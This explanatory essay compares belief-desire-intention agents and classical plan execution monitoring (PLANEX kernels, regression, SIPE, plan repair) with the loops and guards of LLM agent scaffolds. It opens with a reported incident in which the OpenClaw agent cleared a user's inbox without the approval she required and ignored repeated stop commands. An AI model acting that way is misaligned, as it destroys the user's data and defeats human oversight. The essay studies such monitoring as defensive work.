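# What classical execution monitoring and BDI agent research offers to overseeing LLM agents

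## What are BDI agents and LLM agents, and how does each one run?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals (desires) and adopted plans (intentions) as separate data and acts by repeating a fixed cycle of steps that use them. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning. From the 1980s, computer scientists built BDI agents for jobs such as managing air traffic and diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. BDI research overlaps with work on execution monitoring, which dates from the early 1970s. Execution monitoring means comparing the world with what a plan needs or predicts while the plan runs, and responding to differences that matter.

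An LLM agent is a more recent design. It pairs a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program called the scaffold, which calls the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. People give long jobs to both kinds of agent so that they don't have to supervise each step. They therefore depend on the agent to follow its instructions while nobody is watching and to stop when told to. In February 2026, within a few minutes, one LLM agent disobeyed its instructions and kept going after it was told to stop.

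### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source LLM agent, on a Mac mini at home. For weeks it handled a small test inbox without trouble. She then had it work on her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. According to posts reproduced in Willison (2026), her request ended "don't action until I tell you to".

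The agent began clearing the inbox without waiting. Willison describes a screenshot of Yue's chat that covers about four minutes. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told the agent to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". Commands kept appearing between her messages. One included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and another included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reprints a later message in which she told the agent that it had continued until she "killed all the processes on the host".

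The usual explanation of what went wrong comes from Yue, the user. She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the agent's working text with a summary when that text grows too long. She said the summary left out the instruction to wait. When someone on X suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" might be to blame, she answered that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her adding that she might have missed something and had not yet figured that part out.

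When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't settle whether the summary had dropped the rule, because her question gave the model the rule again.

Accounts also differ on how much Yue lost. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 emails. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the whole inbox was lost. The researcher Kate Crawford said the same on a conference stage, according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. The agent's reply to Yue mentioned hundreds of emails "trashed and archived", but archived emails still exist. "Hundreds" is probably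 the safest figure because it is closest to the first-hand material, though it relies on a language model's account of its own actions.

The case raises two questions. Where was the instruction to wait stored, such that it could disappear without Yue or anyone else removing it? And why did a plain order to stop, which she typed four different ways counting the opening question, have no effect on a program running on her own machine? Answering either question requires some knowledge of what happens inside a single turn of an agent.

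### Plans, preconditions and effects

In classical AI research, a plan is a set of actions, usually in order, each with preconditions and effects. An action's preconditions are what must be true before an agent can take it. Its effects are what it makes true or false.

Take the action of archiving message 41 in Yue's inbox. It might have two preconditions: message 41 is in the inbox, and Yue has approved archiving it. Its effects are that "message 41 is in the archive" becomes true and "message 41 is in the inbox" becomes false. If *s* is the set of facts that hold at the moment, an agent may take action *a* only when

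pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*,

that is, when every precondition is among the current facts. The predicted state afterwards is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

the old facts minus those the action makes false, plus those it makes true. A plan reaches its goal if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions leave behind, and the goal holds in the final state.

In this scheme, Yue's approval is a fact like any other. A program that tests preconditions before it acts will not archive message 41 until "approved" appears among the facts, however long it has been running and however full the inbox is. Approval has to come from Yue, so none of the agent's actions should be able to make that fact true. A sensible plan therefore includes a point where the agent waits for her approval. Yue set the same condition in her request, but she wrote it as an English sentence in a chat.

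The formula gives the state that should follow, but the real mailbox may differ, for example because a command failed or because Yue moved the message herself.

### One turn of a BDI agent

The standard description of the BDI cycle comes from Rao and Georgeff's 1995 conference paper, *BDI Agents*. Their main example is OASIS, an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. OASIS ran one agent for each arriving aircraft and several more for shared tasks such as modelling the wind and working out the landing order. Up to seventy or eighty agents could run at once. The BDI design suits this setting because wind and traffic can change while the system is calculating and while an aircraft is flying to meet its assigned time.

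A BDI agent has three stores and a queue. The belief store holds the agent's information about the world, which may be out of date or wrong. The desire store holds objectives, which can conflict. For example, landing two aircraft at particular times may be incompatible with getting the most traffic through the runway. The intention store holds goals and plans that the agent has adopted, each of which it will keep until a stated condition for dropping it is met. The queue collects events from both outside and inside the agent.

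One pass through the cycle runs as follows, using an aircraft agent that has just received a new arrival time.

1. **Generate options.** The interpreter, the program that drives the cycle, reads the event queue and lists the plans that fit. A new arrival time might bring up plans for changing speed or for lengthening the flight path.
2. **Deliberate.** A selection procedure picks some of those options, for instance the one that burns the least fuel.
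3. **Update intentions.** The interpreter adds the chosen options to the intention store.
4. **Execute.** If an intention calls for an action at this moment, the agent performs it. Actions are atomic, meaning that the cycle treats each one as indivisible.
5. **Take in events.** Whatever has happened outside in the meantime, such as a fresh wind reading, joins the queue.
6. **Drop what is over.** The interpreter removes desires and intentions that have succeeded, then those that have become impossible, and starts again.

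The agent takes in outside events on every pass, so the option generator can read them without waiting for a whole plan to finish. An order to stop could arrive this way, but the agent's response would depend on whether someone had written a plan for handling it.

In step 6, an agent drops commitments according to a rule called its commitment strategy, which Rao and Georgeff leave the user to choose. They keep intentions as a separate store because both obvious alternatives work badly. An agent that reconsiders everything at each step spends its time calculating while the world changes, and one that always runs its plans to the end may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense.

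Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the cycle in its pure form is an idealization. It assumes that the agent's stores contain every logical consequence of their contents, which no computer can guarantee to work out. Their practical version, a simplified form of an earlier program called the Procedural Reasoning System, gives up much expressive power for speed. Beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "either/or" or "if/then" statements. Each intention is a stack of plans. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the agent puts a plan for that subgoal on top, much as one piece of software calls another. The agent can have several stacks at once, and some can be suspended until a condition comes true.

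People write the plan library, and the cycle selects plans from it and carries them out but does not invent new ones. Each entry in the library has a body, which lists actions to perform or subgoals to achieve, an invocation condition, which names the event that triggers the plan, and a precondition, which describes the situation that must hold for the plan to be usable. This precondition belongs to the whole plan, whereas in the message 41 example it belonged to a single action. The entry as Rao and Georgeff describe it has no list of predicted effects.

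In practice, users start with plans for the essential situations and add more specific ones as they debug, without having to rewrite the old ones. Rao and Georgeff report that in an air-combat simulation, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with plans cut the time to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day. But users still have to anticipate situations, because step 1 can only offer plans that someone has already written.

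### One turn of an LLM agent

A language model only produces text. To let it act, the scaffold treats certain parts of that text as requests to run a tool, such as a search command or a file editor. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit built on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, describes this sequence in detail.

The scaffold first assembles the context and sends it to the model. The context is all the text the model will receive: the system prompt (standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the session history so far. The model returns ordinary text, one or more tool calls, or both. The scaffold checks each call against its permission rules and either runs it, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. It then appends the results to the history, with a rejection message in place of the result for any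 refused call, and calls the model again with the longer text. After a rejection, the model typically tries another approach or replies that it could not proceed. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool call.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an LLM agent to fix failing tests in a program. In the first turn, the model calls for a test run, which returns three failures. It then calls for the contents of two files. In the third turn, it calls for an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The session ends with a plain-text reply. The model generated each step from the text accumulated so far, rather than following a sequence written in advance or stored in a plan library. Anthropic's toolkit does not cap the number of turns or the cost unless the developer sets a limit.

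OpenClaw and the Hermes agent work similarly. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming the reply and saving the session. Nous Research's *Agent loop* describes how Hermes executes tool calls, appends the results and repeats the loop until the model returns a final text.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window. Every file the model reads and every command's output stays in the history, so searching a crowded inbox can add a lot of text in one turn. When the context nears the limit, the scaffold compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary and leaving the most recent exchanges unchanged. This practice is widespread, and *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, recommends automatic compaction as the default.

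Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary. It advises putting lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold inserts into every request. A developer can also use that file to list what the summary should preserve. Yue's explanation closely fits this warning, because an instruction given in the chat would be among the older messages, and the bulky search results that followed would push the session towards its limit.

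The scaffold determines when a message the user sends during a run enters this loop. Under the default setting in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, as of May 2026, the message waits until the current turn's tool calls have finished and then joins the text for the next model call. Another setting holds it until the run is over, and a third aborts the run at once. Yue was using a version from about three months earlier, so we can't tell from these settings what happened to her messages.

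OpenClaw's scaffold can also end a run without involving the model, which it does when a message consists solely of one of certain stop phrases. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the version numbered 24 February, just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" to the list. Yue had typed both. Judging by the wording and the date, her messages had probably gone to the model as ordinary text, if they reached it at all, and the developers were probably responding to her case.

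### Where the parts sit

The table sets the two designs side by side, with the BDI column following Rao and Georgeff's practical version.

| | BDI agent | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | A store of plain facts about the present, which the program updates as it senses the world | Text in the context, such as tool results and file contents, together with whatever the model absorbed in training |
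| **Goals** | A store of desires; those the agent has adopted also appear among its intentions | Sentences in the user's request and the standing instructions |
| **Plans** | A library that people write before the run, with adopted plans on intention stacks | Text or tool calls that the model produces as it goes |
| **Power to act** | The interpreter, which performs the next action of an adopted plan | The scaffold, which runs the tool calls the model requests and can refuse them |

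The distinction in the row on plans is less clear for some LLM agents. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, includes tools that let certain models create and update a task list, so the scaffold keeps a record of part of the plan. The model still writes the entries itself during the run.

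## How did symbolic agents detect that a plan was failing?

A BDI plan library of the kind Rao and Georgeff describe records when a plan applies but not what each action should bring about, so the agent has little to check results against. Some robot planners of the early 1970s stored the preconditions and effects of every action, and one came with a second program that used this information to monitor the plan as it ran.

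### PLANEX and the triangle table

According to *Shakey the Robot*, the Stanford Research Institute ran a research project on a mobile robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes around seven rooms. A program called STRIPS planned a sequence of actions for each task, and another called PLANEX carried it out. The survey *Report on State of the Art in Logic-Based Execution Monitoring* (Erdem, Eiter and Faber, 2004) calls PLANEX the earliest major treatment of execution monitoring.

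Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives the reasons for monitoring a plan as it runs: an action may not do what it should, sensor data may be wrong, and mechanical inaccuracies introduce errors. Making a new plan after every action would avoid many of these problems, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, rejected this because it required too much computation. In their tests, STRIPS took more than twelve minutes to find one seven-step plan from scratch. They wanted a quicker test that PLANEX could run after each action to find which part of the existing plan still had to run and whether it could run from the current state.

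To illustrate the test, suppose a robot like Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the door between them is closed. The goal is to have the box in room 1.

| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Open the door** | robot in room 1; door closed | door open | door closed |
| **2. Go through to room 2** | robot in room 1; door open | robot in room 2 | robot in room 1 |
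| **3. Push the box into room 1** | robot in room 2; box in room 2; door open | box in room 1; robot in room 1 | box in room 2; robot in room 2 |

PLANEX rearranged this information into a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that one step needs, and each fact's column shows where it comes from. The version below follows Fikes's 1971 layout, which leaves out effects that nothing later in the plan needs.

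| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1: needed by step 1** | robot in room 1; door closed | | | |
| **Row 2: needed by step 2** | robot in room 1 | door open | | |
| **Row 3: needed by step 3** | box in room 2 | door open | robot in room 2 | |
| **Row 4: needed for the goal** | | | | box in room 1 |

Whether the plan can resume at step 3 depends on the cells in row 3 and below that lie to the left of the column for step 3. These cells contain "box in room 2", "door open" and "robot in room 2". Fikes and his colleagues call such a block of cells a kernel. If everything in the kernel for a step is true, running the plan from that step to the end will reach the goal, as long as the actions have the effects given in their descriptions. The kernel for row 4 is the goal itself.

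After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels backward from the goal and runs the step for the first one that is true. If somebody opens the door before the robot gets there, the kernel for step 2 is true, so PLANEX skips step 1. If the robot then hits an obstacle and stays in room 1, that kernel is still true, and PLANEX tries step 2 again. If somebody carries the box to room 3, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

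The table also saved computing time. Testing a fact could require running a theorem prover, and many facts belong to several kernels. "Box in room 2", for instance, belongs to the kernels for steps 1, 2 and 3, so one failed test rules out all three. PLANEX scanned the table in an order that never tested the same cell twice.

Fikes traces a longer case by hand, in which a robot must bring three boxes together using a model of the world that contains three mistakes. Box 1 is already next to box 2, but the model has it elsewhere. An unrecorded box stands in the way, and a door recorded as open is closed. The six-step plan begins with going to box 1 and pushing it to box 2. On the way, the robot bumps into the unrecorded box, takes a picture of it and adds it to the model. The facts in the table haven't changed, so PLANEX runs the same step again, with a route around the obstacle. The robot arrives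 where box 1 should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the box's position. The model now has box 1 next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the push.

Then the robot reaches the closed door. No kernel is true, so PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a five-step detour through a third room to the state just before the last step of the old plan. PLANEX runs the detour, then that last step.

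The 1972 version could sometimes recover without calling the planner, because it stored plans with variables in place of particular rooms and doors. In an experiment on the real robot, Shakey entered a second room on its way to a third and found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found new variable values that made the first kernel true, and sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

### Working backwards from the goal

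The rule for building a kernel doesn't depend on a table. Number the steps of a plan from 1 to *n*, and let *C*(*n*+1) be the set of facts in the goal. The facts that must hold just before step *i* are then

*C*(*i*) = pre(*i*) ∪ (*C*(*i*+1) \ add(*i*)),

which is everything step *i* needs, plus everything the rest of the plan needs that step *i* won't supply. The formula holds only if step *i* makes nothing in *C*(*i*+1) false. If it does, running step *i* would spoil the rest of the plan, whatever was true beforehand. Researchers call this backward calculation regression.

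For the errand with the box, it goes as follows.

- *C*(4) = {box in room 1}, which is the goal.
- *C*(3) = {robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open}. These are the preconditions of step 3. Nothing is left over from *C*(4), because step 3 supplies "box in room 1".
- *C*(2) = {robot in room 1, door open, box in room 2}. Step 2 needs the first two facts. The third is left over from *C*(3), since going through a door doesn't put a box anywhere.
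- *C*(1) = {robot in room 1, door closed, box in room 2}. Step 1 supplies "door open", so that fact drops out.

No step makes anything in the set that follows it false, so the formula applies to every step, and the four sets match the four kernels.

Suppose the robot has reached room 2 and someone brings in a second box. The world no longer matches the prediction, but the plan can continue because no *C*(*i*) includes a second box. If the door swings shut instead, *C*(3) is false because it contains "door open", and *C*(1) and *C*(2) are false because the robot has left room 1. The agent then has to replan, but the new plan needs only one step, since opening the door from room 2 makes *C*(3) true again. If the door shuts after the box is in room 1, the agent doesn't need to do anything.

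Fikes had already stated the rule in words in 1971. Fritz (2005) points out in the survey *Execution Monitoring* that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining steps, which the 1972 paper doesn't mention. The method can therefore use plans from any planner, not just STRIPS, provided that the planner's action descriptions allow regression. Fritz and McIlraith (2007) then proved in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution* that a generalized version of the procedure runs step *i* exactly when the plan from step *i* onwards will work and starting from any later step would not.

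Some monitors work forwards instead. When something unexpected happens, they simulate the rest of the plan from the current state to see whether it still reaches the goal. This needs no stored conditions, but it takes time when the agent most needs to act quickly. Regression does most of its computation before the run but uses more memory. Regression is also still used for other purposes. A blog post that borrows the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a 2026 conference paper that used regression to learn strategies that beat the best existing planners.

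### A plan can work and still be the wrong choice

The conditions above establish that a plan is valid, meaning it will still reach the goal. Fritz and McIlraith also considered whether a plan is still optimal, meaning no other valid plan has become better by some measure such as cost.

In their example, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets and bring them to a depot. Suppose the round trip to market 1 costs 10 and each item there costs 3, while the trip to market 2 costs 20 and each item costs 2. For five items, market 1 is cheaper, at 25 against 30. If the order rises to fifteen items while the agent is on its way, market 1 costs 55 and market 2 costs 50. The plan to visit market 1 is still valid, so a monitor that checks only validity would raise no alarm. A price change at a third market that neither plan visits would not affect the comparison.

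To catch such cases, the planner stores a formula at each step for the cost of the remaining plan, in addition to the conditions for validity. It also stores formulas for the alternatives it considered but did not pursue. Regression expresses all these formulas in terms of facts the agent can check at that step. When a fact changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain it.

Fritz and McIlraith tested this monitor on nine planning problems by changing one number or fact at a time, which gave 2,574 simulated cases. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, and in 340 of those the planner found that the old plan was still the best, so about half of these alarms were false. By design, the monitor compares the plan with optimistic cost estimates for unfinished alternatives, so an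 alternative can look better than it would turn out to be. The resulting false alarms add some planning time, but a plan that passes the test is optimal. On average, the monitor was about 209 times as fast as replanning after every change, and it was slower in only 8 cases.

### Watching the reasons for a plan

The triangle table records some of the reasons behind a plan. The entry "door open" in row 3 shows that step 1 opens the door partly so that step 3 can run. Later planners stored these reasons as causal links. A causal link consists of two ordered actions and a fact that the earlier action makes true and the later one needs, such as "open the door", "push the box" and the fact "door open". The fact must stay true from the end of the earlier action until the later one begins. If it becomes false in between, the link identifies which later action is now at risk, even if that action is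 many steps away.

SIPE, a planner from the 1980s, used records of this kind for both monitoring and recovery. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes how the monitor uses the plan's rationale, which is the planner's recorded reasons for its choices. According to Fritz, SIPE records how long each action's effects must last, for example until a particular later action has run, and marks the planner's assumptions. When a change breaks one of these requirements or assumptions, SIPE applies one or more of eight rules for altering the plan. The rules often keep much of the old plan but can leave subgoals with no actions to achieve them, and the planner then finds actions for those subgoals.

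Checking assumptions directly can expose a problem before any action fails. Erdem and colleagues describe a framework by Karen Myers that does this with "assumption monitors." According to Fritz, Myers also used the SIPE approach to monitor the execution of air campaigns.

A plan also depends on the reasons for rejecting its alternatives. In 1998, Manuela Veloso, Martha Pollack and Michael Cox proposed rationale-based monitoring, which Fritz's survey describes. Their planner sets up monitors during planning, since the world may change then too. Some monitors watch the preconditions of actions in the draft plan. Others watch whatever ruled out an option that the planner would have preferred. If the planner chose a long route because the direct door was locked, a monitor watches the lock, and the planner can reconsider if someone opens it. Checking the kernels for the long route wouldn't reveal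 that the door had been unlocked, because the long route remains valid throughout.

Fritz criticizes the method for assuming that the planner can judge an alternative's quality without working it out. In the market example, the better choice depended on the size of the order, so a fixed ranking of the two markets would have been wrong for some orders. Watching more alternatives also brings more interruptions. Erdem and colleagues note that Veloso, Pollack and Cox wanted to balance sensitivity to changes in the world with stability of the plan.

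A finished plan can omit a rule that shaped it. Fritz adapts an example in which an agent must fell a tree and carry it home, and her doctor has told her to rest whenever she is very tired. The planner expects her to tire after three chops, so it produces the plan chop, chop, chop, rest, chop, chop, carry. But she is very tired after two. The third chop is still physically possible, so its preconditions hold, and a monitor that checks only preconditions and the goal will let her continue and faint. The doctor's rule affected where the planner put the rest, but the plan lists only actions. Fritz and his co-authors had the planner write its assumptions into the plan, with a check for "not tired" before each chop. If a check fails, the agent discards the plan and makes a new one.

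### Plans that leave the order open

Shakey's plans fixed the order of all their steps, even where the order made no difference. This can make a monitor abandon a plan too early. Suppose a robot has to turn off a light and then close a window. Turning off the light requires "light on", and closing the window requires "window open". Regression gives {light on, window open} as the condition for starting at step 1, and {light off, window open} for starting at step 2. If a passer-by closes the window first, both conditions are false, and the goal is still unmet because the light is on. A PLANEX-style monitor calls for a new plan, although the robot only has to turn off the light.

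A partially ordered plan avoids this by listing the actions with only the ordering constraints that the goal requires. Each complete order that respects those constraints is called a linearization. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) calls such a plan viable if at least one linearization has a final stretch that would reach the goal from the current state. In the example, the order "window, then light" has a final stretch that needs only "light on" and "window closed", and both are true.

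Muise and colleagues' algorithm starts from the goal and finds every action that could come last in the plan. For each one, it works out what must be true before the action for the goal to hold afterward, then removes the action and repeats the process on the rest of the plan. This gives a list of conditions, each paired with the action to take if it holds, starting with those closest to the goal. A second program compiles the list into a decision diagram, a branching set of true-or-false tests on the state that ends in an action. SIPE and the planner Prodigy also handled partially ordered plans, but they monitored the causal links of all the remaining actions, whereas this method can resume from any point in any order the plan permits.

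On problems from an international planning competition, the partially ordered plan remained usable in up to 2.5 times as many states as the fixed sequence. Some problems showed no gain, and the count includes states that could never occur. Using the diagram to find an action was 2 to 17 times faster than checking the conditions one by one. The researchers measured this speedup on plans with a single fixed order, so it comes from the diagram and not from partial ordering.

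The benefits were much larger on problems the researchers designed to show what a flexible order can do. In one set, a random fact could become false before every action. As the plans grew longer, the fixed sequence's chance of reaching the goal fell towards zero, while the partially ordered plan always succeeded. But a monitor for *k* actions in no particular order needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 different conditions, which Muise and colleagues found unwieldy beyond about fifteen actions.

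### Replanning or repair

When no part of the old plan fits the current state, the agent needs a new plan, unless its designers would rather have it alert a human operator. Replanning means making a new plan from the current state, and plan repair means changing the old plan as little as possible. PLANEX combined the two by having STRIPS make a new plan to reach any one of the kernels and then resuming the old plan. Fikes and colleagues reported that a short sequence of new actions was typically enough.

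Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that repairing a plan is no easier in the worst case than making a new one. Finding out whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast general method. Starting from a plan for another problem doesn't help, even if the two problems differ by a single fact in the goal or the starting state.

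An agent can't always repair a plan quickly, even when only one fact has been added to the goal. If it could, it could start with an empty plan, which achieves an empty goal, then add the facts of any goal one at a time and repair the plan after each. Planning from scratch would then be quick too.

Nebel and Koehler also showed that insisting on small changes to a plan can make replanning harder. For some simple classes of problems, a computer can find a plan from scratch in polynomial time, but deciding whether a new plan can keep a given number of the old steps is NP-complete. They concluded that keeping as much of the old plan as possible makes sense only when abandoning planned steps itself has drawbacks.

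These are worst-case results, and Fritz advises treating them with caution because several researchers have found repair faster in practice. The PRIAR system, for example, repaired plans for stacking blocks 30% to 98% faster than it could make new ones. Nebel and Koehler had already objected to this evidence because the test problems belonged to an easy class in which the robot never has to put a block down temporarily. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) provides stronger support. It compared the two approaches experimentally and found that repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could also be faster.

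Fox and colleagues call this closeness plan stability. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that they borrowed the word "stability" by analogy from control theory. One simple measure is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, where a lower count means a more stable repair. When Fikes's robot found the door closed, four steps of its plan remained. The new route kept all four and added two, so the count is 2. This count misses the fact that the robot now enters room 2 through a different door, because "Go to room 2" appears in both plans.

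Stability, or how close a repaired plan stays to the original, matters most when other people rely on the plan. Someone who has already approved a forty-step plan can review two new steps far more quickly than another forty. Earlier repair systems tried to stay close to the old plan but couldn't guarantee finding the closest one. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presented the first method with that guarantee.

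Fritz is sceptical of changing a plan as little as possible as a general goal. He argues that if changing a plan has real drawbacks, designers should state them and have the planner weigh them against everything else. Otherwise the agent may keep a poor plan because it's familiar. I find this persuasive where the drawbacks are easy to state, but the effort of reviewing a new plan is hard to express as a penalty per step.

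### What a monitor depends on

All of these methods need a correct description of what each action requires and does. In 1977, John McCarthy described the qualification problem, the impossibility of listing every condition under which an action will have its intended effect. PLANEX repeats failed steps, which is a problem when the description is wrong. For example, if pushing a handle is described as opening the door, but the handle is broken, the condition for pushing it stays true and the robot may push it forever. Replanning may not help, because the planner uses the same faulty description.

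Fikes and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested that if an action repeatedly failed to produce an effect listed in its description, the system could delete that effect, narrow the preconditions to cases where the action works, or change the program that performs the action. They had no algorithm for making these changes.

A monitor also needs a vocabulary that covers everything important. Shakey's model described its seven rooms in about 160 logical statements. The conditions for continuing a plan can include only facts that the vocabulary can express. If it has no term for a person standing behind the box, "nobody behind the box" can't be a precondition, and the robot will push the box even when someone is there. Even a fact the vocabulary can express has no effect unless somebody makes it part of a goal, a precondition or some other check. In the message 41 example, the user's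 approval protects the message only because the designer made it a precondition of archiving.

Finally, the facts have to reach the monitor in a form it can test. Fritz and McIlraith assume that another process has already estimated the current state. That can be a substantial job. The Remote Agent software on NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft had a dedicated component that inferred the hardware's state from sensor readings. Estimates can also be wrong, and checking takes time. Craig Boutilier, whose work Fritz summarizes, pointed out that most monitors ignore both problems. They also treat a condition that is false now as if it will still be false when the plan needs it. A traffic jam on a road the agent won't reach for several hours may clear by itself, but a regression-based monitor would trigger replanning at once. Boutilier's alternative weighs the chance of such failures against the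 effort of checking, but it requires probabilities that designers may have no good way to estimate.

Wilkins's SIPE sets aside the sensing problem by assuming that new information arrives as logical statements. On Shakey, the programs that moved the robot had to produce those statements. When the robot bumped into a box, the movement program took a picture and added a description of the box to the model. PLANEX worked only from the model, so if the movement program had put the box in the wrong place, PLANEX would have tested its kernels against that wrong location.

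## Can an LLM agent's actions be checked in the same way while it works?

PLANEX could check a plan because people had written down what each of Shakey's actions required and what it changed. An LLM agent's tools usually come with only a name, a list of arguments and a description in English. But the scaffold receives every tool call before running it, so a developer can write conditions for the tools that matter and have the scaffold test them first.

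A tool call can be wrong because the world has changed since the agent last looked, or because the call breaks a rule. The scaffold has to check the current state of the world to catch a change, and it needs the rule, and often a record of the agent's earlier actions, to catch a violation.

### Rereading the state before an irreversible action

Suppose an LLM agent that manages a company's data reads that a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, has passed validation. The agent starts composing a call to make that snapshot the official copy, but another program marks the snapshot as failed before the call arrives. The precondition for the call, that the snapshot has passed validation, no longer holds when the agent acts.

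A guard that rereads the state when the write happens can catch this, but it needs a way to identify which changes matter. If the other program had only updated an audit field, the snapshot would still be usable. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several guards on this point. They wrote preconditions and effects for sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database. They tested each guard in 3,520 trials. Another program made the action unsafe in 1,600 trials, made a harmless change in another 1,600, and changed nothing in the remaining 320.

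| Guard | Blocks the action if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | never | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| **Epoch** | anything in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| **Version** | the record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| **Predicate** | a precondition is now false | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes trials in which the other program had already done the job, which is why the predicate guard scores higher than no guard.

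The predicate guard ignores irrelevant changes for the same reason that PLANEX ignored a second box in the room. But it covers less than a PLANEX kernel because it tests only the conditions for the next action. An LLM agent rarely has the rest of its plan in a form that a program can test.

These figures don't measure how often a stale reading is harmless in practice. The researchers designed the test so that half of the changes were harmless, and the 80% arises because one in five of those harmless changes left the record's version number unchanged. In a further test with randomly timed changes, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. A developer choosing between the two guards would need to know the share of harmless changes in their own system.

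The guard also has to check and write in a single operation. When it read and checked the record, then wrote in a separate step, it did no better than having no guard if the researchers forced a change into the gap. With random timing, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe because the gap was so short. That rate may be acceptable for restarting a job, but less so for a deletion that nobody can undo.

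Another weakness appeared in tests where small language models proposed the actions. The version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. When the guard took that number from the model's tool call, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version. When the scaffold recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe writes.

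The predicate guard can catch only the dangers that its list of preconditions covers. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their list left out, such as an approval that had expired or a new job that depended on a file due for deletion. The predicate guard missed all five. The cruder epoch and version guards caught three of them because the record had changed. This is McCarthy's qualification problem again, and it is a reason for developers to keep a version check on the few actions whose preconditions they are least sure they have listed.

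Adding a missing precondition may not be enough to prevent a wrong action. The researchers added "no job depends on this file" to the preconditions for deleting a file. If another program was registering a job at the same moment, the guard could still read the old list of jobs, and it allowed the deletion in all 100 trials. The problem went away only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

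A blocked agent may try again. In trials where no retry could be safe, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when the refusal mentioned only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when the record was up to date, to 5.2% when the current record came with a message that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the precondition. The guard can block the retries too, but with a better message the agent wastes fewer turns on them.

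### When a tool fails or returns a wrong answer

PLANEX also tested the facts after each action, which is how it detected that the robot hadn't moved. In most LLM agents, the model itself has to detect failures from a tool's output.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models do this. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task once normally and four times with a fault. Some faults produced an error message, while others produced correctly formatted output with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Faults were either temporary, so a retry would work, or permanent. The researchers counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table gives average recovery rates when the prompt warned the model that tools might fail.

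| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Error message** | 81% | 38% |
| **Wrong content, no error** | 28% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing failed. When a tool returned wrong content, it completed about 6% without the warning and a little over 25% with it. So the model could detect some of the bad outputs but usually didn't check for them without the warning. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks where nothing failed, but only 5 points in recovery. The models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

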